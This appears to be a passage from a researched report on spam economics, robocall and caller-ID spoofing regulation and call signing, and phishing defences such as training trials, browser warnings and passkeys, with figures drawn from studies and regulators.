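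The cost estimate also covers only the United States, while the revenue estimate is worldwide, so adding other countries' costs would raise the ratio. If the rest of the world lost as much as the United States, the ratio would be 200 to 1. None of these corrections changes the main conclusion, because even if the true cost were only a fifth of the estimate, spam would still cost others about 20 times what it brought in.

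Governments also struggled to stop the trade partly because many of its customers and its banks were in different countries. Americans put 76 per cent of the items in baskets at EvaPharmacy, one of the largest sellers, and Americans also bore the $20 billion. The banks were in places such as Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, where selling the goods may not have been illegal. At Rx-Promotion's rate, processing fees across the whole trade would have come to only about $17 million a year, but the banks and processors that earned them bore little of the harm. Visa could give foreign banks a reason to stop because they needed access to its network, whatever the local law allowed.

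### Organised fraud today

A gang that steals money directly can spend more to find each victim than a pharmacy can spend to find a customer. At Storm's response rate and a price of $80 per million messages, finding one customer would cost almost $1,000. A pharmacy would lose money spending that much to get a $98 order, but it would be worthwhile for a fraudster who can take $5,000 from each victim. People may also fall for a lie more readily than they buy pills, as they did with the postcards. The thin margins that made spammers vulnerable in 2008 are so a poor guide to modern fraud, although fraudsters who talk to their victims for weeks have labour costs that Storm did not.

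Payments are also harder to block when victims send a bank transfer or cryptocurrency, because the criminal needs no merchant account and no brand owner has a reason to complain. But criminals who switch to cryptocurrency can lose customers. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, studied the leaked records of vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. Those customers were buying a service and could give up, whereas a fraud victim who believes that a fortune or a relationship is at stake may let the criminal explain, step by step, how to buy cryptocurrency.

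Organised fraudsters still share suppliers. In May 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network found that Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, had laundered at least $4 billion since August 2021, some of it from online scams. In October it cut the group off from the American banking system. The messaging service Telegram had already closed Huione's marketplace, where scammers could hire money launderers, but many sellers moved to a rival marketplace on Telegram. Their move suggests that Huione's marketplace was easier to replace than a spammer's bank had been in 2011.

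Researchers can't tell from infiltration how much of today's fraud depends on such suppliers, because they see only the groups they manage to enter or whose records someone leaks. Sellers could defeat the order-number method by numbering orders at random. Business records also contain little about the buyers. One visitor to EvaPharmacy put Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, in the basket. The logs don't show whether the order went through, whether the pills would have contained the drug, or what happened to the patient.

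## Robocalls and false caller ID: call counts and the record of regulation

*Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why unwanted calls are harder to stop than unwanted texts. A phone company has to decide whether to connect a call before anyone has spoken, and software that listens in has to judge the words as they arrive. An email provider can read a message and compare it with millions of others before the recipient sees it. Phone companies can't do this with a call, so they have relied heavily on the caller's number, which is easy to fake.

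### Cheap calls and unchecked numbers

If the caller's phone company has no direct link to the recipient's, it routes the call through one or more intermediate carriers, which may be in other countries. Each carrier passes on the caller's number as it received it. The signalling system that older networks use dates from the 1970s and cannot check that number, because its designers assumed that only trusted phone companies would connect to it. Internet telephony opened the network to thousands of small companies, but the protocol for internet calls has no built-in check either.

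Spoofing has been possible since phone companies introduced caller ID in 1987, according to *Spoofing Against Spoofing* (2023). It became a mass problem once calls were almost free. Callers pay nothing for unanswered calls. If a fraudster dials a million numbers at half a cent per minute, and one person in ten answers and listens for 30 seconds, the campaign uses 50,000 minutes and costs $250. That is about three times what spammers paid to send a million emails in 2008, but a ringing phone is harder to ignore than a message in a junk folder.

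Making robocalls also takes less skill than it used to. Altwlkany and colleagues, who work for the communications company Infobip, write that AI coding assistants let people without programming experience use cloud calling services. Translation tools and synthetic speech let them record a message in a language they don't speak.

### American law from 1991 to 2021

Congress regulated automated calls before the internet made them cheap. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) traces the FCC's powers to three laws. One, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, prohibits most automated calls to mobile phones, and recorded advertising calls to homes, unless the recipient has agreed. It also led to the Do Not Call Registry of 2003, which lets people refuse sales calls from live callers too. Another, the Truth in Caller ID Act, signed in December 2010,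 bans false caller ID when the caller intends to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value.

These rules mainly targeted callers, and a fraudster abroad could ignore them. The TRACED Act of December 2019 put more of the responsibility on phone companies. Under an FCC rule in the Federal Register (2020), they had to introduce call signing in the internet-based parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Smaller companies had until 2022 or 2023, and companies that bring foreign calls into the country had until June 2023.

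### How call signing works

Call signing, also known as STIR/SHAKEN, is the telephone counterpart of DKIM, the digital signature used for email. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how a signed call travels:

1. The caller's phone company considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It puts the number, its own name and a grade of A, B or C into a digital token, signs the token with a secret key and attaches it to the data that set up the call.
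3. Any carriers in between pass the token along.
4. The recipient's phone company uses a public key to check who signed the token and whether the information is intact.
5. Its software considers the grade along with other evidence, then connects the call, labels it "spam likely" or blocks it.

The grade, or attestation level, states how much the signing company is prepared to vouch for.

| Level | What the signing company vouches for | Typical case |
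|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, who has the right to use the number | A household using the number its phone company assigned |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number | An office displaying a number it got from another company |
| C (gateway) | Only where the call entered its network | A call from abroad |

A company needs a digital certificate to sign calls. An industry body sets the conditions for getting one and, because certificates expire, can exclude a company that breaks the rules.

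Even an accurate A-level signature confirms only that the caller has the right to use the number. A fraudster who rents a number from a legitimate provider has that right, so the provider can correctly sign the calls at level A. The Congressional Research Service explains that the system examines only a call's routing data, so it can't detect a scam or an AI-generated voice. *Spoofing Against Spoofing* objects to the FCC describing call signing as caller ID authentication, because carriers often don't know whether a customer is entitled to display a number.

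### Where call signing fails

Call signing works only on internet-based networks. If a call crosses an older circuit, the signature can disappear, even if the companies at both ends have modern equipment. TNS, which sells call-screening services, found that 85 per cent of the traffic between the seven largest American carriers in 2025 carried a valid signature, and 93 per cent of those signatures were A-level. The Congressional Research Service puts the fully signed share of all American calls at about 45 per cent. Small and rural carriers are further behind, partly because replacing old equipment is expensive.

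In its summary *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, TransNexus, which sells call-signing software, counts eight submissions to the FCC in which commenters blamed older parts of the phone network for undermining the system. INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), which represent smaller carriers, wrote in their submission that the number of illegal robocalls remained high despite widespread signing.

Foreign calls are the second gap. About 90 per cent of robocalls seem to come from within the United States, but a large share of the illegal ones, possibly most, start abroad. The American company that receives a foreign call must sign it, but usually knows only which foreign carrier delivered it. The company therefore gives the call a C grade, which is accurate but doesn't help the recipient decide whether to answer.

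Some companies also give A grades to calls that don't qualify for them. The FCC cites figures from TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that also sells caller identification, showing that 89.4 per cent of calls originated by the ten providers that generated the most robocalls carried an A. TNS's figures imply that about 79 per cent of all traffic between the largest carriers had an A-level signature. The samples differ, but if they are even roughly representative, an A alone is no reason to think that the caller is honest.

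Phone companies have a financial reason to be lenient about scam calls, because they earn money from the calls they carry. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting scam calls from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated investigations had identified it as the source.

In May 2026 the FCC proposed stricter standards for A-level signatures and a requirement that each company make detailed checks on the companies sending it calls. Since October 2025 it has also been considering a rule that would show recipients a verified name alongside an A-level signature. People would learn more from a name than from a number, but a dishonest provider could vouch for a false name just as it vouches for a false number.

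### How many robocalls Americans receive

The best-known count comes from YouMail, a company that sells a call-blocking app. YouMail measures the calls directed at its millions of users and scales the result up to the whole country (Enterprise Security Tech, 2026). People who install such an app may get more robocalls than average, and YouMail benefits if the problem looks serious. The count covers attempted calls, including some that the app stopped, although YouMail's releases describe them as "received".

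YouMail's annual robocall total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, with 52.8 billion calls in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports that the monthly count fell from about 5 billion in April 2025 to just under 3.8 billion in October, the lowest since December 2023.

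Robocall volume was also fairly low in January 2026 (ConsumerAffairs, *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers*, 2026). It was higher by late spring, with just over 4.1 billion calls in May (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.1 Billion Robocalls in May*, 2026) and just over 4.25 billion in June (YouMail, *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June*, 2026). July's total was the highest in a year, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026).

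| Month | Robocalls (billions) | Change from a year earlier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3.8 | −24% | YouMail |
| December 2025 | 4.1 | −6% | Telecompetitor |
| January 2026 | 3.9 | −18% | ConsumerAffairs |
| May 2026 | 4.1 | −15% | YouMail |
| June 2026 | 4.25 | −5% | YouMail |
| July 2026 | 4.35 | Little change | ConsumerAffairs |

Many of these calls are lawful and some are useful. In October 2024 YouMail classed 31 per cent as notifications, such as school closures, and 21 per cent as payment reminders, according to Telecompetitor (2024). Another 36 per cent were telemarketing and 12 per cent were scams. YouMail sorts calls by subject, so its categories don't show how many were legal. Telemarketing is lawful if the recipient has given written consent, which YouMail can't check.

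The number of telemarketing and scam calls has changed more than the total number of robocalls. *Still getting robocalls?* (Keane, 2025) reports that telemarketing and scam calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in 2025, the highest level since 2019. These averages come from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and the 2025 figure covers only the part of the year before its October report. By July 2026 the monthly number had fallen back to 2.13 billion, almost exactly the 2024 average.

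Researchers can check the counts with a honeypot, a set of phone numbers monitored for unwanted calls. A team at North Carolina State University monitored up to 66,606 lines for 11 months and recorded 1.48 million unsolicited calls, or about two per line each month. Altwlkany and colleagues monitored about 12,000 American numbers at a time between June 2025 and February 2026. They recorded 693 calls per number, or more than 80 a month, even counting the weeks when the system was off. By comparison, YouMail's figures imply about 13 calls a month per person.

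A change in robocalling alone can't explain the fortyfold gap between the two honeypots. Infobip's pool of American numbers changed constantly, and recycled numbers may attract calls meant for their previous owners. The system also rejected most calls, which may have led automated diallers to try again. Honeypots are therefore useful for studying who calls and how, but unreliable for estimating how many calls an ordinary person gets.

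They can also show a trend if the researchers keep their method constant. In a 2025 study of about 3 million calls, the North Carolina team found that robocalls had been declining but that callers had learned to get around call signing. YouMail's chief executive, Alex Quilici, told CBS News that robocalls had declined considerably until late 2023.

Complaints followed the same trend in those years, although people may simply have given up complaining. The FCC received 164,000 complaints about unwanted calls in 2021 and 119,000 in 2022, according to an FCC order (2023). It received about 135,000 in 2023. The Do Not Call Registry received about 1.6 million robocall complaints in 2025, or 133,000 a month. That was 44 per cent more than in 2024 but a third of the 2017 rate.

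### Dating the stages

| Stage | Robocalls | Caller ID spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| First serious abuse | By 1991 with older equipment; 2003 to 2008 over the internet | By 2004 |
| Recognition | 1991; by 2009 for internet robocalls | Between 2007 and 2010 |
| Defence at scale | Not shown in the United States | Not shown in the United States; November 2025 in Italy, for calls from abroad |
| Lower harm | Not reached | No evidence |

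Congress recognized the problem of spoofing fairly quickly. It held hearings within about three years of the first known abuse and banned fraudulent spoofing within seven. Large phone companies took another decade to start signing calls, and the signing system was still incomplete in 2026.

The stage for defence at scale is empty for robocalls partly because the data are inadequate. Carriers block many calls, and the Congressional Research Service notes that call signing has been credited with an 11 per cent fall in high-volume, illegal and spoofed robocalls from 2021 to 2022. But unwanted calls later rose to a six-year high, and no public series separates the calls that ring from those that carriers stop. Email providers could show by about 2005 that less spam was reaching inboxes even as the total grew, but phone companies have not shown anything comparable for robocalls.

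Some callers may also have switched to text messages, which phone companies don't sign. The blocking company Robokiller estimated that Americans received an average of 7.3 billion automated texts a month in 2021 and 19.2 billion in December 2023. A fall in calls could therefore overstate how much protection people gained.

### Which defences reduced the calls

The Do Not Call Registry had 258 million active registrations in 2025. Like the CAN-SPAM Act for email, it mainly restrains law-abiding companies, which get a clear list of people not to call and risk penalties if they ignore it. Fraudsters ignore it, and robocalls made up 61 per cent of the more than 2.6 million complaints to the registry that year.

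The government has imposed large fines but collected little of the money. The FCC can impose a penalty but can't go to court to collect it, so it has to ask the Justice Department. Between January 2018 and November 2023 the FCC referred nine cases to the department, which actively pursued two. Neither body collected any of the penalties that the FCC imposed in 2023. In 2024 a federal court ordered a man in Idaho to pay $9.9 million for thousands of spoofed calls. That year the Justice Department also settled with a company that had helped to send billions of illegal robocalls, but suspended the $10 million penalty because the company couldn't pay. A bill before Congress in May 2026 would require phone providers to post a bond before they start business, so that some money would be available if they broke the rules.

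Blocking apps compare incoming calls with lists of numbers that have drawn complaints. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) explains that these apps tend not to work well because a caller who can display any number can abandon one as soon as it is listed. Researchers have therefore tested virtual assistants that answer calls and question the caller before the phone rings. One such assistant, RoboHalt, judged about 89 per cent of calls correctly in tests. At that rate it would misjudge about one call in nine, which could be a serious problem if the call was from a hospital.

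Altwlkany and colleagues came across a simpler deterrent by accident. On some days their honeypot rejected every call, and on others it answered with a message saying that the number was out of service and the call was being recorded. Far fewer robocalls arrived on the days it answered, which may mean that diallers drop numbers that look useless or risky. But the researchers didn't assign the days at random, so the drop could have another cause.

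**Tracing calls** shows investigators where illegal traffic enters the network. The Industry Traceback Group, which a telecoms trade association set up in 2015, starts by asking the recipient's phone company which company handed it the call. It then asks that company the same question, and continues until it reaches the source or can't trace the call any further. A call signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call. Regulators can act against a company identified by a trace, but the trace itself doesn't stop any calls.

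**Cutting off providers** is the strongest sanction, because a phone company can't deliver calls if other companies refuse to deal with it. In November 2026 the FCC gave American networks two days to stop accepting traffic from eight companies that had ignored traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026). *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) reports that the FCC had shut out about 1,400 violators in 2025 by the time of publication.

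The number of removals is a poor measure of their effect. Some companies lost access because of defective paperwork, including 14 that the FCC removed from its database of approved providers for failing to correct their filings. The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 per cent of the illegal calls it had analysed. If that is typical, removing a few such carriers could stop more illegal calls than removing 1,400 small companies.

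Removing those 25 carriers might not reduce robocalls for long, because they may be as easy to replace as the domain registrars that spammers used. The FCC's database listed 10,872 voice providers in April 2026, and the agency wants its new rules to stop excluded operators from returning under a new company. Total robocalls fell during 2025, and the removals may be part of the reason, but by July 2026 they were back at their July 2025 level.

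The FCC has also begun to restrict who can obtain phone numbers. On 19 November 2026 it barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American numbers (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Direct access lets a company get numbers without going through another carrier. The vote, which was also a response to Chinese espionage, is too recent to have had a measurable effect on robocalls. Fraudsters can still rent numbers from many other providers.

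**Blocking foreign calls that display domestic numbers** has produced the clearest result. Since 19 November 2025, Italian phone companies have rejected an average of 7.5 million such calls a day, or almost four a month for every resident. Companies can apply the rule without judging the caller's intent, because a call from a foreign network should not normally display an Italian number. The main exception is a call from an Italian mobile customer roaming abroad, so companies need a way to recognise these customers.

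The Italian figure counts rejected calls, including repeated attempts by the same caller, so it doesn't show how many people were spared fraud. Fraudsters can still display a foreign number or find a company in Italy to place their calls. But the rule stops one common kind of spoofing before the phone rings, which American call signing has not been shown to do. The same rule would be more disruptive in the United States, because foreign call centres often display an American client's number with permission.

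Americans get far more robocalls than other people, and Italy's success doesn't explain why. In the Infobip honeypot, each available American number received about 160 times as many calls as each foreign one. The foreign numbers were spread over many countries and languages, while one English recording can reach almost everyone in the United States, a large, rich country.

### Cloned voices

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a robocall in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told Democrats to save their vote for November. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned them, later said he wanted to warn people about AI. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls on the network, had signed them at the A level, which certifies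 that the caller has the right to use the number displayed.

Investigators identified the companies behind the calls in about two weeks. On 8 February the FCC ruled that the 1991 Act's restrictions on "artificial" voices cover voices generated by AI, so callers need consent to use them. The ruling settled the question without a new law, but it changed little for fraudsters, whose calls were already illegal.

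Lingo agreed in August 2024 to pay $1 million and to check its customers more carefully. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million the following month. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of every charge in June 2025. Lingo was easier to discipline than Kramer, who had ordered the calls, because it had a business to protect and needed the FCC's permission to keep operating. The FCC cites its order against Lingo as one of the models for the checks it proposed in May 2026.

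Few victims of voice cloning can expect such a fast investigation. The New Hampshire calls imitated the president during an election and went to thousands of people, some of whom alerted officials and reporters. The Industry Traceback Group investigates selectively, when complaints or calling patterns suggest a harmful campaign, and a criminal who clones a teenager's voice and calls one grandparent leaves no such pattern.

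Call signing can't detect a cloned voice, and the experiment by Mai and colleagues showed that listeners often can't either. One bill before Congress would make callers disclose when a robocall uses AI to imitate a person, and would raise some fines. Honest companies would probably comply, but fraudsters have no reason to. A relative who gets a call from a cloned voice can hang up and call back on a number already stored in the phone, which works however good the imitation is.

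### The cost of unanswered calls

People have protected themselves from robocalls mainly by not picking up. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2020, about eight in ten American adults said they generally didn't answer mobile phone calls from unknown numbers. Most checked for a voicemail, but one in seven ignored voicemails too. Unanswered calls were a serious problem at the time because health departments were phoning people who might have caught Covid-19.

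The habit protects people from fraud, but it also makes them harder to reach. Robocallers mostly call during working hours. In the Infobip honeypot, 61 per cent of calls to American numbers came between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on weekdays, with a peak at 10 a.m. Doctors, schools and employers also call during these hours, so it is hard to tell from the time of a call whether it matters.

Nobody has reliably estimated the total cost of missed calls, but survey response rates give an idea of the effect. The response rate to Pew's telephone surveys fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 6 per cent in 2018, so interviewers had to try about six times as many numbers for each completed interview. Robocalls are only one likely cause, because mobile phones and caller ID also spread during that period.

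The cost of the interruptions is easier to estimate. At the July 2026 rate, Americans would get about 25.6 billion telemarketing and scam calls a year. If each call took ten seconds and people valued their time at $20 an hour, the cost would be about $1.4 billion. That is somewhat more than the $1.1 billion Americans reported losing to phone fraud in 2025. However, many victims never report their losses, and some calls never ring.

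Honest callers also suffer when software misidentifies them as robocallers. Calls without an A-level signature are more likely to be labeled "spam likely" or blocked. A clinic whose rural carrier has old equipment may be unable to get that signature, and a patient who sees the label has good reason not to answer.

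## Phishing: workplace trials and account-security records

Many employers send their own staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. Researchers have turned these exercises into trials on thousands of people who were doing their normal jobs and didn't know when a test would arrive. The results give little reason to hope that people will learn to protect themselves, but login records show that some technical defences work even after a criminal has fooled someone.

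### From chat rooms to relayed codes

The AOL phishers of 1994 and 1995 worked in chat rooms, but by 2003 criminals were sending bulk emails posing as banks, eBay and PayPal, with links to copies of their login pages. The FTC brought its first phishing case that July, and the industry set up the Anti-Phishing Working Group later that year.

Some banks responded by requiring one-time codes, which customers read from a small device or a text message, so that a stolen password alone was not enough to log in. But in July 2006 phishers got around the codes that Citibank gave its business customers. Their fake site asked for both the password and the code, then passed them to the real site before the code expired.

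This live relay took more skill than collecting passwords, until criminals could get software that automated it. In 2022 Microsoft described a relay campaign that had targeted more than 10,000 organisations in less than a year. The attackers' server sat between the victim and the real login page and copied the session cookie, a piece of data that keeps a user logged in. The attackers could then use the cookie to enter the account without a password or a code.

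Phishers also moved to text messages, which don't pass through an employer's email filter. In the summer of 2022, criminals texted links to fake company login pages to employees of two internet companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. They got into Twilio's systems and reached customer data. Three Cloudflare employees also entered their passwords, but the attackers could not log in because the company required its staff to use physical security keys.

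### A trial of training at a hospital system

In embedded training, staff who click on a simulated phishing email immediately see a lesson. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Over eight months in 2023, each employee received one simulated email a month from a set of ten. A fifth of the staff, chosen at random, saw only an error page if they clicked. The others saw a page of general tips, an interactive lesson with questions, or a version of one of these adapted to the email they had clicked on.

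Ho and colleagues summarise the benefit as a 2 per cent reduction in failures, an absolute figure rounded up from 1.7 percentage points. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.8 per cent of untrained staff and 12.0 per cent of trained staff clicked, a relative reduction of about 12 per cent. A statistical model that adjusts for the choice of email, the month and previous failures gives a relative reduction of 9.5 per cent.

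If an employer sent one email of average difficulty to 10,000 staff, about 1,380 would click on it without training. Training would prevent about 170 of those clicks. The wording of the email would make a much bigger difference. At the rates in the trial, about 185 people would click on a message about a problem with their login account, and about 3,080 would click on one about a change to the vacation policy.

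A criminal may need only one click. If ten employees receive the average email and each decides independently whether to click, the chance that at least one does is 77 per cent without training and 72 per cent with it.

The trial also showed that phishing fools more than a few careless people. In the first month 9.7 per cent of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

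Few staff learned much from the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent. Completion rates were about the same for first and repeat sessions, so people weren't simply tired of repeating the training.

The hospital's compulsory annual course did no better. Employees who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before. Since everyone had to take the course, the data can't rule out a benefit that never fades. But earlier research found that people forget such lessons within months, so if the course worked, recently trained employees should have clicked at least somewhat less often.

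### Lessons, reminders and false confidence

An earlier trial found that embedded training made people more likely to click. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied 14,733 employees of a large company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. Each received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months, and a random half saw a training page if they fell for one. The half assigned to training clicked on 6.1 per cent of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with 5.2 per cent (3,087 clicks) for the other half. They also went beyond clicking 27 per cent more often, for example by entering a password.

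One explanation is that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey after the trial, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

The same research group later tested whether people benefit from the lesson itself or just from a reminder that phishing exists. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over six weeks. Some of those who entered their login details on the fake site saw a lesson. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A control group received no follow-up.

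| Response to a first failure | People who failed at least once | Clicked on exactly two emails | Clicked on all three | Entered login details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 37.0% | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Lesson | 151 | 33.1% | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email, no lesson | 136 | 26.5% | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The warning reduced clicks more than the lesson did and was about as good at stopping people from entering their login details. The last column rests on only ten people in the control group, one in the lesson group and two in the warning group. The warning also involved the employee's manager, so it was more than a reminder. Still, the result fits the hospital data, in which trained staff did slightly better although most had barely looked at the lesson.

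Making the most susceptible employees take the training did not lead to significant improvement, and neither did offering chocolates for reporting a phishing email. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly said they learned nothing new from the lessons. They had been busy or distracted when they clicked, which is hard to fix with more information.

The effect may depend on what the lesson says. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email had a 20 per cent chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9 per cent for those who hadn't. Most of this gap came from lasting differences between employees. Clicking and then seeing the lesson appears to explain the rest, raising the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage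 points.

Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so Hydari and colleagues can't separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the click, but they could compare different lessons. The increase largely disappeared when the lesson page appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or explicitly told people to report suspicious messages. Pages that pointed out the clues in the email made the increase slightly worse.

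### Why earlier studies looked better, and the case for training

Many earlier studies had no control group. They compared an organisation's click rates at the start and end of a training programme, often for different emails. An employer that began with the hospital's vacation email and ended with its login-account email would see its click rate fall from 31 to 2 per cent even if nobody had learned anything, and a company that sells training could present that fall as a success.

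Other studies took place in laboratories. In one experiment, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the training and learned something because they paid attention, but an employee who wants to get back to work can close the page. Laboratory studies therefore show what training can do for people who take it seriously, which is different from what an employer gets from a training programme.

There is still a reasonable case for training. The hospital trial's 1.7 points average the results of all staff in the training groups, including those who had not yet clicked a link and so had not seen a lesson. The benefit was probably larger for people who had seen one. People in the control group may also have learned something from the unexplained error page they saw after clicking.

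Interactive lessons look most promising. In the hospital trial, people who had completed one were 19 per cent less likely to fail a later test than people who had received one without finishing it. This may be because more conscientious employees were the ones who finished. Ho and colleagues point out that people who completed the static page showed no such advantage, which suggests that the lesson itself helped. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because finishing the static page took only a click, while finishing the interactive lesson meant answering every question. Even if all staff completed the lesson and gained the full benefit, about one in ten would still click on an average phishing email.

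### Warnings and staff reports

The 2021 trial had more encouraging results for warnings. The company put a notice above the simulated emails for two thirds of the staff, which cut the click rate from 10.1 per cent to 3.6 per cent. A longer notice that listed the suspicious features did about as well, at 3.3 per cent. Warnings help people when they are deciding whether to click, without relying on what they remember from a course.

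In the trial, however, the notice appeared only on simulated phishing emails. In normal use a filter would also put it on some genuine messages, and employees might learn to ignore it. The warnings would therefore probably work less well over several years than they did in the trial.

Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10 per cent of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. If 100 people in a company received the same phishing email, the IT department could expect its first report within about five minutes and could then delete the remaining copies.

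In the last five months, staff reports identified 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails. About two thirds of all reports were accurate, and software sorted most of them, so the IT department had to check only about one and a half reports a day by hand. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. An organisation can benefit from its most alert employees even if it can't make everyone alert, although someone can still click before anyone reports the email.

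### Blocklists and one-time codes

Browser makers began warning users about known phishing sites in 2006, when Firefox and Internet Explorer both added the feature. The browser compares each page's address with a list of dangerous addresses and shows a full-page warning if it finds a match. Users don't have to recognize the phishing site, but the warning appears only if somebody has already found the site and it has been added to the list.

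Delays in listing phishing sites limit how many people browser warnings can protect. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Sunrise to Sunset* that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security companies detected it about nine hours after the first victim arrived, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. In 2024 Google's Chrome began checking addresses against a live list, because the copy on a user's computer could be up to an hour old. Google expected the change to block 25 per cent more phishing attempts.

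One-time codes are very effective against a thief who automatically tries thousands of stolen passwords without contacting their owners. They are weaker against live phishing, because a code that the user types into a false page also works on the real one.

Password managers give some protection against fake sites because they fill in a password only at the address where the user saved it. An empty password box on a familiar-looking page is therefore a useful warning, but a user who thinks the software has made a mistake can still copy the password by hand.

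### Why a security key defeats a false site

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey works in the same way but is stored on a phone, on a computer or in a password manager. Both replace the shared secret of a password with a pair of mathematically linked keys:

1. When a customer registers with a bank, the device creates a pair of keys for the bank's web address. It keeps the private key and gives the bank the public one.
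2. At each login, the bank's site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser checks which address it is connected to and passes that address to the device with the challenge.
4. The device looks for a private key that belongs to the address. If it finds one, it asks the customer for a touch, a fingerprint or a PIN and then signs the challenge.
5. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the signed data contain its own address and the latest challenge.

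Suppose the customer follows a link to bank-login.example, a perfect copy of bank.example that relays everything to the real bank. The real bank sends a challenge, and the false site passes it on. But the browser is connected to bank-login.example, and the device has no key for that address, so it signs nothing even if the customer believes the site is genuine.

The criminal can't get the secret by asking the customer for it over the phone, because the customer never sees it. Recording an old signature doesn't help either, since the next login will use a different challenge. If the customer creates a new key on the false site, the real bank will not recognise it.

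Criminals can still get around passkeys. Many services let a user who has lost a passkey log in with a password and a code sent by text message, so a phisher can use a fake site to tell the user that the passkey isn't working and ask for those instead. Malware can steal the session cookie after a genuine login. A passkey also can't protect a customer who logs in to the real bank and sends money to a fraudster.

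### Takeovers by login method

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts. Google's summary of the research gives the share of attempts that each login check stopped.

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
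| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Out of 1,000 targeted attacks, 240 would get past a text-message code and 100 past a phone prompt. These figures probably overstate the protection that codes and prompts give today, because relay software has spread since 2019. Security-key users were a small and unusually careful group, so their perfect score doesn't mean that nobody with a key can lose an account. But Google's experience with its own workforce supports the result. The company began requiring keys in 2017, and by mid-2018 it had found no successful phishing of work accounts among more than 85,000 employees.

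Extra checks also inconvenience honest users. In a sample of 1.2 million legitimate users, 52 per cent failed to sign in when Google required an extra check, although 97 per cent got into their accounts within a short time.

Passkeys are spreading quickly. In a 2025 survey by the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standard, 69 per cent of respondents had turned on at least one. Microsoft has created new personal accounts without passwords by default since May 2025. But people who turn on a passkey may still rely on other ways to log in. By late 2024 people had used passkeys on 800 million Google accounts for a total of 2.5 billion logins, or about three per account in two years. The figure is low partly because many people stay logged in for months, but most of these accounts probably still accepted a password.

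The change is hardest for people with old phones, shared computers or nobody to help when they lose a device. A company can issue each employee two security keys and run a help desk, but a private customer has to buy the keys, usually for $25 or more each, or trust a phone maker to store passkeys and restore them if the phone is lost.

### Dating the stages

| Stage | Bulk phishing | Live relay of login codes |
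|---|---|---|
| First serious abuse | 1994 to 1995 at AOL; about 2003 at banks | 2006 |
| Recognition | 2003 to 2004 | By 2022 |
| Defence at scale | Browser warnings from 2006; measured protection at Google by 2019 | Not shown |
| Lower harm | No evidence | No evidence |

Recognition of phishing took about ten years counting from the first AOL attacks, or about a year counting from the main wave of bank phishing. For live relay, the table dates recognition to January 2022, when the US government told its agencies to adopt login methods that resist phishing. Specialists had understood the problem since the Citibank attack 16 years earlier.

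2019 is a cautious date for defence at scale, because providers were filtering phishing emails and browsers were blocking fake sites long before anyone published good data on account takeovers. Sender authentication had also made it harder to forge a company's exact email address. An effective defence against relay attacks exists, but too many accounts still allow a weaker login.

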